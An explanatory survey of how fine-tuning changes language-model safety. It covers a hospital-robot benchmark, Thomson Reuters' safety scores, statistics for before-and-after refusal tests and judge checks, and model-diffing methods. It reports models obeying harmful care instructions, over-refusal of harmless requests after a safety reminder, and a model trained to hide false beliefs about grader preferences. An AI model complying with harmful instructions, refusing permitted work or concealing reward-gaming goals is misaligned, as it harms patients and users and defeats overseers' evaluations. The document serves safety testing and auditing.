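*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tests models, including medical fine-tunes, for use in hospital robots. Nakao and Takemoto used GPT models to help write 270 harmful instructions, such as telling the robot to ignore an emergency alarm or to give one patient another's medication. Each model received a description of a simulated hospital room and a list of 11 robot skills, and replied with commands or a refusal. An LLM judge decided whether each response broke any of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The violation rate is the share of responses that did.

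Seven of the 14 medical models had lower violation rates than their general-purpose counterparts. On average, the medical models' rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.451).

That average is close to zero because increases and decreases cancelled out. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe in its 4-billion-weight version and safer in its 27-billion-weight version. These differences probably come from each developer's data and training method. The medical subject matter doesn't explain them, since all the models share it, and neither does the starting model alone, since UltraMedical and OpenBioLLM were both built on Llama 3.

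With 270 instructions per model and violation rates between 50% and 80%, the standard error of the difference between two paired models is about 3.4 to 4.3 points, so a gap of less than about 7 to 9 points could be due to chance. Some of the seven improvements and some of the increases may not be real.

The choice of comparison model also matters, because a model fine-tuned from a raw text predictor never had the chat version's safety training to lose. Some harmful instructions sound like ordinary care, such as raising the oxygen supply on a life-support machine. A model may obey such an instruction because it treats the person giving it as authorized to do so.

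Nakao and Takemoto also tested the 17 least safe models with a reminder to behave responsibly added to their prompts. The reminder lowered the average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%, but it made the smaller MedGemma model refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%. A hospital that adds its own safety wording to a fine-tuned model's prompt should therefore repeat the tests on both harmful and harmless instructions with that wording in place.

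### Thomson: one average, three safety tests

Vendors rarely publish safety scores for both the starting model and the tuned one. Thomson Reuters, the news and legal-information company, published both in 2026. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues) describes two models for law, tax and journalism: Thomson-1.0-Large, made from Qwen3.5-397B, and Thomson-1.0-Small, from Qwen3.6-35B. The company trained all the weights, using continued pretraining, preference training and reinforcement learning. The larger model resembles Tenet and Composer 2 in size and method much more than the small models used in most safety experiments do.

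Thomson Reuters ran every model in the same harness with the same prompts, which avoids the main problem with Harvey's figures. The table gives the safety results (higher is better).

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson-1.0-Large | Change | Qwen3.6-35B | Thomson-1.0-Small | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | +45.8 | 78.5 | 98.5 | +20.0 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 | −6.4 | 48.7 | 56.3 | +7.6 |
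| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 93.4 | −2.5 | 89.2 | 89.1 | −0.1 |
| Average | 71.4 | 83.6 | +12.2 | 72.1 | 81.3 | +9.2 |

The large model's safety average rose by 12 points, but political neutrality accounts for the whole rise:

(45.8 − 6.4 − 2.5) / 3 = 12.3.

(The published averages differ by 12.2 because of rounding.) Without political neutrality, the average falls from 81.3 to 76.9.

Political neutrality is how even-handedly a model treats contested political subjects. Changing it was one of the company's aims, and a news organisation has good reason to care about it. Adversarial testing uses prompts meant to make the model misbehave, so it is the closest of the three to an attack success rate. Researchers use "robustness" for anything from resisting manipulation to answering consistently when a question is reworded, so a fall in it doesn't necessarily mean more harmful answers.

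If the adversarial score is the share of attacks that the model withstood, its drop from 95.9 to 93.4 means that failures rose from 4.1% to 6.6%, an increase of about 60%. This change may still be due to chance. If the tests were pass-or-fail, it would take about 650 prompts per model to distinguish the adversarial result from chance, and about 450 for the robustness result.

The small model became more robust, although the company used the same general pipeline for both sizes. So a vendor can't test the small version of a product and assume the large one changed in the same way.

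### How Thomson Reuters tried to prevent forgetting

Forgetting, in this context, means losing abilities or behaviour that the starting model had. Chen and colleagues describe precautions at each stage of training.

They began by changing the model's political values. They compared its activations on politically sensitive prompts with those on neutral ones, which gave them a direction v, and then edited the weights to remove part of that direction from the model's internal outputs. For a weight matrix W, the edit is

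ΔW = b(vᵀW), with vᵀb = −λ,

where λ is the share of the direction to remove and b determines where in the output the correction goes. The simplest choice is b = −λv. The team instead put more of the correction where the model's predictions were least sensitive to it. For the same reduction in unwanted political answers, their edited models' token probabilities moved 51 to 80% less from the original's than with the simpler method. A short round of preference training followed.

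The next stage was continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens. About a third was the company's own documents, a third was synthetic text based on them, and a third was general material meant to keep existing abilities in use. This last part is called replay. The team then merged the result with the model from before this stage:

W_merged = W_before + α(W_after − W_before),

where α is between 0 and 1. They found that heavy training followed by a merge with a small α worked better than gentle training. LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter runs all reduced forgetting, but they reduced what the model learned about the new field by a similar amount.

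After merging, the team skipped a separate round of supervised fine-tuning because they had found it quickly damaged general abilities, even with varied data. They used preference training instead, with some examples chosen to restore performance in mathematics, science, safety and other languages. Reinforcement learning came last, and its first stage also covered safety.

The team watched for drift throughout with *CapTrack*, a collection of existing benchmarks. It tests whether each checkpoint differs from its starting model in what it can do, how it tends to behave by default, and whether it follows required formats and procedures. To run the tests often, the team kept only about 10 to 15% of the examples in each benchmark, chosen to avoid near-duplicates. It used mostly different benchmarks for the final results, which is good practice because scores on a test used to pick checkpoints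 aren't independent evidence.

CapTrack seems weaker as a safety monitor. Chen and colleagues reported that refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 percentage points after the change of political values. The company calls the models from that stage Snowdon. In the final results, the large Snowdon model scored 78.8 on adversarial testing, 17 points below Qwen, and 42.2 on robustness, 24 points below Qwen. The small one lost less than 2 points on either test.

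These figures don't directly contradict each other, because the team measured the 0.8-point drop with reasoning switched off and doesn't say clearly which size of model it tested. But anyone who looked only at the refusal figure would have badly underestimated the damage to the large model. Later training recovered most of the loss. However, the company presents the output of each stage as a complete model that an organisation could use directly, so a customer could end up with a version from before the recovery.

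### Was forgetting almost eliminated?

Chen and colleagues say their method achieves its gains while "almost completely eliminating the forgetting problem common to narrow domain adaptation". They name coding as the only area with mild forgetting. In their main table, the large model improved on its starting model in 20 of 25 rows and scored lower in the other five, which were coding, factuality, mathematics, robustness and adversarial testing.

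The large model's coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9, mostly because of Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Its score there dropped from 54.0% to 48.3%, or about five tasks. The standard error of that difference is about 7.5 points, so the drop alone is weak evidence of a decline. The small model's score also dropped, from 45.2% to 40.5%, which makes a real decline more likely. The large model's two published coding scores average 40.8, not 39.9, so one of the figures may be wrong. The mathematics score fell by less than a point.

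Factuality fell from 76.2 to 73.7, which could matter more to a law firm. The category combines tests of recalled facts, of handling contradictory documents, and of questions that the supplied documents can't answer. The first two scores hardly changed, so the fall must come from the third. If the category score is a plain average of the three, the third score fell from about 75 to 68. That would mean the tuned model was less likely to respond that the documents didn't contain the answer.

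The company's tests of long research reports also show a slight loss of factuality, measured by checking a report's claims against the sources it cites.

| Subject | Factuality: Qwen | Factuality: Snowdon | Factuality: Thomson | Completeness: Qwen | Completeness: Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Tax | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Journalism | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

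Chen and colleagues describe factuality as one of the largest improvements, which is true if you compare Thomson with Snowdon. The training made the reports more complete, but Thomson was slightly less factual in all three subjects than Qwen, the model the company started from.

The average for general abilities, by contrast, probably exaggerates the gain. It rose from 73.5 to 76.7, mostly because the score for handling long documents jumped from 53.0 to 75.3. Snowdon already scored 74.6 on that test, although its training had targeted political values, and the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B scored 73.8. The 53.0 may therefore come from a faulty test run. Without that test, the average rises only from 76.0 to 76.9.

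Long documents and political neutrality together also account for just over half of the rise in the overall score, from 73.0 to 78.5. The overall score excludes adversarial testing because hidden filters on commercial models would have made comparisons with them unfair. Excluding it is sensible when ranking competitors, but it removes a relevant safety result from the comparison between Thomson and Qwen.

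The claim about forgetting is therefore roughly right for general abilities, which is impressive after such heavy training, but not for safety, where two of the large model's three scores fell. Thomson Reuters has released the small model's weights, so outsiders can at least run their own tests comparing it with Qwen3.6-35B.

### What a survey can't establish

A survey of finished models can show that safety changed but usually not why, because many developers don't publish their data or settings, and two fine-tunes of the same model may differ in a dozen ways. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* partly deals with this by including models adapted under controlled conditions. The Thomson results include a model from partway through training. Without it, nobody could have learned that the large model's worst safety scores appeared after the change of political values.

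Released models may not be typical either. A company may withhold a model if it finds a serious safety problem, which would make surveys too reassuring, but hobbyists can publish models without ever testing their safety. Models with public weights are also easier to test, so surveys can easily miss products like Tenet and Composer 2. The share of surveyed models that became less safe is therefore not a good estimate of the risk in any particular purchase.

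Surveys also become outdated. The medical models in Nakao and Takemoto's study came from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, and newer models have since replaced all four.

### Should a test of the starting model count for its descendants?

Developers of well-known models often publish safety evaluations, but the results may not apply to what others build from those models. A January 2024 policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, objected to the similar idea that a model with guardrails against high-risk instructions should not count as high risk. It noted that the companies developing such models were also selling fine-tuning services, which it described as fundamentally at odds with those guardrails.

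The surveys support that objection. Khan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models need their own evaluation, under conditions like those they will be used in. *Safety Drift in Human-Centered Coding Agents* makes the same argument about programming tools, which companies often adapt to their own code after release. It warns that unsafe behaviour can return while performance on the task stays level or improves, so a customer would not notice the problem in everyday use.

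The best argument against requiring the same safety tests for every fine-tune is cost. A small developer may be able to afford an afternoon of LoRA training but not a full safety evaluation, and some light fine-tunes do no measurable harm. The requirement would mostly burden people whose models hardly anyone uses.

Thomson-1.0-Large scored within 2 points of its starting model on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two difficult tests of knowledge and reasoning, but its safety scores moved by between 2.5 and 46 points. Evaluations of what a starting model knows will therefore often still apply after fine-tuning, unless the new training covers the same subject, while evaluations of what it refuses to do are much less likely to apply.

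A reasonable rule would let vendors reuse the original developer's evaluation of dangerous knowledge when the new training data doesn't involve such knowledge, but require a new test of refusals for every commercial release. Medical and legal products would also need tests specific to their fields. The vendor is the obvious party to run these tests, since the original developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Present law does not make that responsibility clear. *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, 2026) lists fragmented liability among the risks of fine-tuning.

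## How to run a before-and-after safety test

The basic test is to send the same harmful requests to the starting model and the fine-tuned model and compare how often each refuses. Either score can be misleading because a model's responses are partly random, judges sometimes mislabel them, and a second training run on the same data would have produced a slightly different model.

### How far scores move by chance

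Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council measured some of these effects in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They used LoRA to train two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on equal numbers of examples from Dolly and Alpaca. They ran each training five times, changing only the random seed, which sets random elements of training such as the order of the examples. They saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Including some extra runs, they tested 150 checkpoints on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

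Training on Dolly or Alpaca always made the models answer more harmful requests, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, Llama answered 73% of the requests after four passes through Dolly with one random seed and 82% with another. That is a difference of about 40 requests between two models that a vendor would describe identically.

The team also tested individual checkpoints five times each at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it always chooses the most likely one. The scores varied again, and more for fine-tuned models than for untuned ones. When asked to insult Asian students, one checkpoint scolded the user on one attempt and wrote xenophobic abuse on another.

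The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its footnotes link to the versions without instruction tuning. If the experiments used those versions, the "before" scores come from models that had little safety training to lose. That would matter less for the findings about random variation.

Fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini were, by contrast, safer on average than the original, again with a wide spread. According to its training log, OpenAI checked each new model against its usage policies before releasing it, so its safeguards may explain the improvement. A test on a hosted service measures the model and the provider's safeguards together. OpenAI also flagged the researchers' account for "Political Campaigning", and they had to drop ten requests from part of the test, so a tester should get the provider's permission first.

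Fraser and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time, repeating both the training and the generation of answers, and testing at all the settings users can change. They also advise grading how harmful each answer is. In their tests, one model answered a request for insults with a harmless remark about the economy, and the judge marked this as a failure, the same as another model's string of abuse.

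### One-word answers and unreliable comparisons

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that many safety studies choose their training settings arbitrarily and so may test models that nobody would release. They recommend choosing settings based on how well the model does its new task, as a vendor would. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice science, and on the Alpaca dataset.

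The share of harmful answers generally rose during the first one or two passes and fell later, while task accuracy kept improving. Testing after only one pass would have overstated the harm in the version a vendor would choose. But in the Dolly and Alpaca experiments by Fraser and colleagues, harmfulness rose or stayed level through all five passes. Because the pattern varies, the only safe choice is to test the checkpoint that will ship.

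Some of the models also answered safety requests with a single letter or word, because they had been trained on multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. When asked how to destroy the evidence of a murder, one model replied "FALSE". Llama Guard 3, a judge model made by Meta, marked that reply as unsafe, although it would not help anyone do this. After training on the multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-8B's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 35.8%, but much of that increase is probably judge error.

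Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, alongside safety scores. High perplexity suggests that the answers may be incoherent. Counting very short answers is a cruder check that anyone can do.

The choice of judge or test could reverse a conclusion. For the smallest Llama model, Llama Guard reported fewer harmful answers as training went on, while SORRY-Bench's own judge reported more compliance. An 8-billion-weight Llama trained on mathematics looked safer than its starting model on SORRY-Bench and less safe on another set of requests. (Tests of released models disagree in the same way.)

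These problems also affect comparisons of remedies. On the same Llama model, the team tried SafeLoRA, which adjusts a finished LoRA to protect safety behaviour.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary LoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| SafeLoRA, safest checkpoint | 49.7% | 2.5% |

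The safest SafeLoRA checkpoint had learned very little mathematics. The most accurate one kept nearly all the gain in accuracy and gave less than half as many harmful answers as ordinary LoRA. Reporting only the 2.5% would make SafeLoRA look better than it is, and reporting only the 49.7% would make it look worse. The result did not hold for Qwen3-8B trained on science questions, where the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint gave more harmful answers than ordinary LoRA (9.7% against 5.7%) and was slightly less accurate.

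A fair comparison requires choosing both checkpoints by the same rule. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) also compares the loss of safety at matched task accuracy, so that a method can't look safe just because it taught the model less.

### What to keep the same

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published guidance on automated testing called *Best Practice* (2026). It requires identical scoring in every comparison but allows different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance. For a safety test, the prompts should match too. The guidance doesn't cover refusal testing, but much of its advice still applies.

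The tester should run both the vendor's final files and the starting model with the system prompt, tools and temperature that customers get. Running the tuned model without the vendor's system prompt is also useful. If the model refuses 90% of harmful requests with the prompt and 60% without it, much of its safety depends on text that somebody could edit.

A tester who hosts the starting model can accidentally damage it, for example by compressing it too far or using the wrong chat template (the markers that show where each turn begins). The comparison would then understate what fine-tuning broke. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests first checking that a model roughly reproduces its published scores. It also advises keeping the answers, the judge's verdicts and all the settings.

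### Which requests to send

The numbers in this table are only a suggestion for a mid-sized commercial product.

| Type of request | Number | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests | 400 | Lost refusals |
| Harmless look-alikes | 250 | Over-refusal |
| Requests from the vendor's field, half of them harmless | 200 | Lost caution in the product's main use |
| Long conversations | 100 | Failures that appear only after several turns |
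| The same types in each other language served | As above | Losses that an English test misses |

Public test sets can supply many of the general requests. SORRY-Bench covers 44 categories of harm with ten requests each, which is enough to estimate an overall rate but not a rate for any one category. A vendor may have trained its model on public requests, so some of the test requests should be new and private.

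The public test set XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and includes 200 dangerous prompts for contrast. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) analyses refusal of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones together, which makes the results easier to interpret. A tuned model that refuses fewer requests of both kinds has become more compliant in general. If it refuses fewer harmful requests but more harmless ones, it has become worse at telling them apart.

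People who know the vendor's field should write the test requests specific to it. For a legal product, they might ask how to backdate a contract and, as the harmless counterpart, how courts detect backdating. They should also decide before the test what counts as a good answer. The right response to a risky medical question may be a warning or a follow-up question, and a judge that looks only for refusals would mark both as failures.

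Models can also behave inconsistently over a conversation. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) gives the example of a language lesson in which a model follows several instructions and then refuses a harmless one. A model might also comply with a harmful request after several friendly turns. The tester can write a conversation in advance and give both models the same history before the final request. Letting each model write its own replies is more realistic, but the two conversations then diverge, so it is best to use both methods.

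Every language needs its own test, because the multilingual experiment described earlier found losses in Portuguese that testing only in English could miss.

### How many answers to collect

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to each of four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using four temperatures and five random seeds for word sampling. An LLM judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single answer matched the majority label of five answers for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

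As with the repeated attempts on APEX-Agents, extra answers make the average score more precise only up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty:

variance of the score = (V + S/K) / n,

where n is the number of requests, K is the number of answers to each, V is how much the requests differ from one another, and S is how much repeated answers to one request differ. Collecting more answers shrinks only the second term. In an example where difficulty is spread evenly, going from one answer to four halves the variance, and no number of answers can remove more than two thirds of it. With a fixed budget, adding new requests usually improves the average more.

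Collecting several answers to each request is still useful, because it shows what a persistent user could get. If a model helps with a harmful request 10% of the time, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting help. About five answers per request is a reasonable start for a product that runs at a moderate temperature. The report should give both the average rate at which the model helped and the share of requests it helped with at least once.

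Miller warns against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. A model that helps with a harmful request 40% of the time at its normal temperature may refuse every time at temperature zero, so the test would miss the problem.

### Checking the judge

Fine-tuning often changes a model's style, which can affect a safety judge's verdicts. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise a judge's false negative rate (the share of harmful answers it misses) by up to 24 percentage points. Suppose the true number of harmful answers rises from 60 to 80 after fine-tuning, while the false negative rate rises from 5% to 29%. The judge would report about 57 harmful answers both times, and the tester would conclude that nothing had changed.

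A judge can also make random errors more often on one model's answers than on another's. Larsen looked at requests for which a model gave exactly the same answer five times at temperature zero. The judge gave differing verdicts on these identical answers for 9 of 154 requests with one Qwen model and 1 of 643 with Llama.

Adding more judges may not help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges with human labels on 6,642 answers. The judges' accuracy varied with the model that had written the answer, and on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Averaged over all the tests, they did little better than chance, but that figure exaggerates the problem for ordinary use because the human labellers saw only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded clear refusals. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety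 Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) is more relevant to specialist products. It reports that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

People should grade a random sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote each one. The sample has to include answers that the judge passed as safe, so that the tester can find harmful ones the judge missed. Two people should grade each answer, so that the tester can see how often humans disagree. If the test covers several languages, each needs its own sample.

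### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. A tester sends 400 harmful requests to both models and records whether each one refused or complied.

| | Tuned model refuses | Tuned model complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model refuses | 303 | 45 | 348 |
| Starting model complies | 15 | 37 | 52 |
| Total | 318 | 82 | 400 |

The refusal rate has fallen from 87.0% to 79.5%. To check whether this could be luck, the tester looks only at the 60 requests on which the models differ. If fine-tuning had made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and we would expect about 30 each way. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from that:

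(45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 900 / 60 = 15.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 one time in 20 and a value of 15 or more about one time in 9,000, so the loss is very unlikely to be due to chance. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which here gives 14.0. When only a handful of requests changed, an exact test is better. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish model, uses an exact test that treats each change as a coin toss.

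The tester should also report the likely size of the loss. With b requests changing one way, c the other way and n in total, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(60 − 900/400) / 400 = 1.9 points.

The 95% interval for the loss is therefore about 3.8 to 11.2 points. If the tester had compared the two refusal rates as though they came from different requests, the standard error would have been 2.6 points. That comparison would need about 765 requests per model to match the precision of the paired test. If each model answers each request several times, the tester averages each model's results for each request, takes the difference between the two averages, and calculates the standard error from those differences. Treating 400 requests with five answers each as 2,000 independent results would make the test look more precise than it is.

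These calculations account for chance but not for a biased judge. People can check the 60 changed requests in only a few hours. Suppose they find that the judge was wrong about 12 of the 45 and 3 of the 15, and that nothing changed on those requests. Removing these 15 requests leaves 33 against 12, which gives a statistic of 9.8, still well above 3.84. They should also check some of the unchanged requests.

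A tester who breaks the results into ten categories and tests each at the usual 5% level has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, even if nothing changed. Comparing several checkpoints creates the same problem. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends paired comparisons with a correction for the number of comparisons.

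A significance test doesn't show whether the loss is acceptable, because it doesn't measure how harmful each failure is. Forty-five fake product reviews would matter much less than five sets of instructions for a weapon. The tuned model complied with 82 harmful requests, up from 52 before fine-tuning, so the tester should read its responses to the 45 that the original model refused.

### When the test finds no failures

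A vendor may report that its model gave no harmful answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. A clean result in 300 trials therefore still allows a true failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, a service that receives 50,000 harmful requests a month could give 500 harmful answers.

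The limit holds only if the trials are independent. Thirty requests translated into ten languages are not 300 independent trials, because a model that refuses a request in one language will often refuse it in the others. Miller found that accounting for this almost doubled the standard error in a mathematics test built from translated questions. The limit also applies only to requests like the ones in the test, so passing a test of plain requests is no evidence that the model will refuse disguised ones.

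### Why each update needs a new test

A buyer who receives one fixed set of weights needs to know how much that checkpoint's answers vary, and can find out by asking each question several times. Variation between training runs doesn't affect this buyer, because the vendor has already chosen the run.

A vendor that retrains a model with the same data and settings could get a version that differs from the last one as much as the two Llama models that answered 73% and 82% of harmful requests. To learn how reliable its recipe is, the vendor has to train several models with different seeds and test them all. It may then ship the safest one, but it should retest that model on new requests, because the lowest of several noisy scores probably understates how often the model answers harmful requests.

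A buyer whose vendor sends updates faces both kinds of variation and should ask for a new test with each update. A new test is also needed when the system prompt, tools, compression or hosting company changes.

A full test of every version isn't practical for a product that changes several times a day, as Cursor says Composer does. The vendor could run a short test on each version and the full test at fixed intervals. But with 100 requests instead of 400, the test in the worked example would detect the same 7.5-point loss only about half the time.

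Testers should compare each new version with the original starting model as well as the previous release. If five successive updates each lower the safety score by 2 points, comparisons with the previous release alone could miss the total drop of 10 points, because each 2-point drop could look like noise.

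## Finding unexpected changes by comparing outputs

A before-and-after safety test detects only the kinds of change its designers thought to look for. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to alter ten facts. The model's scores on yes-or-no questions about its attitudes barely changed. But when they compared longer answers from before and after the edits, they found that the edited model often digressed to Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. One of the ten edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the new material had probably carried over into unrelated answers.

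Researchers call this kind of open-ended comparison *model diffing*. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares it to the "diff" tools that show programmers which 50 lines of a million-line program have changed, so that they don't have to reread the rest. Some methods compare the models' weights or activations, but the ones below need only their answers or token probabilities.

### Asking a language model what changed

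Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, use one language model to compare two others:

1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts, taken from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. A third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each pair of answers and lists the differences.
3. Software groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group as one claim, such as "Model A gives shorter answers". The software drops a group unless at least 65% of its differences point to the same model.
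4. An LLM judge checks each claim against the original answers without knowing which model the claim is about. Claims that fail are discarded.
5. The judge checks the surviving claims on answers to 500 new prompts.

The last step matters because any large set of answers contains coincidences that look like patterns.

Kempf and colleagues score the claims in five ways. The acceptance rate is the share of claims that survive step 4. Frequency, f, is how often the claimed behaviour appears on the new prompts. Accuracy, a, is how often the judge then attributes it to the right model (guessing gives 50%). Three language models also rate how interesting and how abstract each claim is.

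Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into a single score, equivalent to f(2a − 1), which can hide important findings. In a comparison of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version trained on risky financial advice, the claim that the tuned model gives harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%, for a score of 0.03. The claim that its answers are shorter had a frequency of 82.6% and an accuracy of 94.2%, for a score of 0.73. An auditor who read only the highest-scoring claims might miss the harmful advice.

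The team also tested a method from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). It runs both models' answers through another model and uses a sparse autoencoder to break that model's activations into recognisable features. It then finds the features that appear more often in one set of answers. This method and the language-model method did about equally well on accuracy, frequency and interestingness. The language-model method produced more abstract claims, and usually more of them passed the first check.

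A comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite shows the difference in abstraction. One method found that the newer version "uses tables", and the other found that it used more pipe and hyphen characters, which is how tables are written in plain text. Both were right. The team counted the tables and found that the share of answers containing one had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, a change Google had not documented. An auditor checking whether a model has become less cautious would probably get more from the abstract claims, while a company whose software parses the answers might care about the characters.

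The method also needs testing on models that hardly differ, to check that it doesn't always find something. Pope and colleagues use a similar method and correct for the number of claims tested, so that only about 5% of the accepted claims should be false. They applied it to a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, they accepted none of the 135 claims. On prompts about named people and other subjects, they accepted about 10 of 50, mostly because the model's answers had become vaguer or less accurate.

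### How the choice of prompts limits the search

Kempf and colleagues also tested both methods on a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights, which some of them had helped train in an earlier project to assume its user is a woman. Neither method detected this assumption. The model showed it when asked "What should I wear to a wedding?", but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring it out. Even when both models answered each of those 57 prompts 200 times, the assumption appeared in under 7% of answers, and no more often in the tuned model than in the untuned one.

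Rare behaviour is hard to find because it may not appear in 1,000 answers, and if it appears only once, that is too few to form a group in step 3.

An auditor is more likely to find unexpected changes with prompts that resemble the product's real use. For a medical model, that would mean patients' questions, including ones where the right answer is a warning, along with some general conversation and some harmful requests. *PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) describes a method that can show which kinds of prompt deserve more attention. The software represents each prompt and its answer together as numbers, then looks for groups of similar prompts on which two models' answers differ. In a comparison of Qwen 3 with Gemma 3, one such group was questions about who played a character, to which Qwen kept answering "Morgan Freeman".

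Another option is to let an AI agent write the prompts as it goes. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that questions both models for up to ten rounds, following up on anything odd. It rarely reported a difference between two identical models, and it nearly always found subtle changes better than a similar agent that could see only one model. It was better at finding what had changed than at finding what triggered the change. In one test, a model switched its indentation style in Python code only if the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the different indentation but didn't connect it to animals. An auditor could similarly learn that a model sometimes gives dangerous advice without learning what triggers it.

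This agent missed the Gemma model's assumption about women too, but it found that the tuned model no longer said it was an AI that can't give medical advice when it responded to safety-critical questions. Nobody had meant to remove that disclaimer, and a test for gender assumptions would not have shown that it was gone.

### Diff Mining

Token probabilities can show a change that is too small to appear in the answers. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models over ordinary web text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each position they calculate how much more likely the tuned model considers each possible next token v:

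Δ(v) = log p_tuned(v | text so far) − log p_start(v | text so far).

They keep the 100 tokens with the largest increases at that position, then count how often each token makes the list. By default they use the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, or 30,000 positions in all. (They subtract logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates its probabilities, but the ranking comes out the same.)

Suppose that a vendor has secretly trained a model on cake recipes, and that only four tokens in its vocabulary are of interest. After "She opened the", fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" from 0.0001 to 0.0008, so Δ, the change in log probability, is log 8, or 2.08. The probability of "door" falls from 0.30 to 0.29, so its Δ is −0.03.

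| Text so far | cake | oven | door | noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She opened the | +2.08 | +0.92 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| The train leaves at | +1.79 | 0.00 | +0.41 | −0.01 |
| Scientists have found a | +1.61 | +0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If we keep the top two tokens in each row, "cake" scores 3, "oven" 2 and "door" 1. The tuned model would still write "cake" after "She opened the" less than once in 1,000 attempts, so someone reading its answers would be unlikely to notice anything.

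Real models behave in much the same way. Kocher and colleagues examined a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights trained on false facts about baking. Its score for "cake" was higher than the starting model's at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions. They also tested versions trained on a mixture of baking documents and ordinary text, with up to twice as much ordinary text as baking documents. For every mixture, Diff Mining found more baking-related tokens than an earlier method based on activations, and an AI agent given Diff Mining's tokens was better at identifying the training topic.

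The method also worked on a case of subliminal learning, in which a model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on numbers. "Cats", "cat" and "kitten" were among the top four tokens. A vendor that trains on another model's output could use the method to check for traits that no text filter would catch.

The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B. Other researchers had given it 52 false beliefs about what AI graders like, then trained it to hide them. One belief was that graders prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. Although the model was not asked about the beliefs, Diff Mining found tokens related to more than a third of them, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language.

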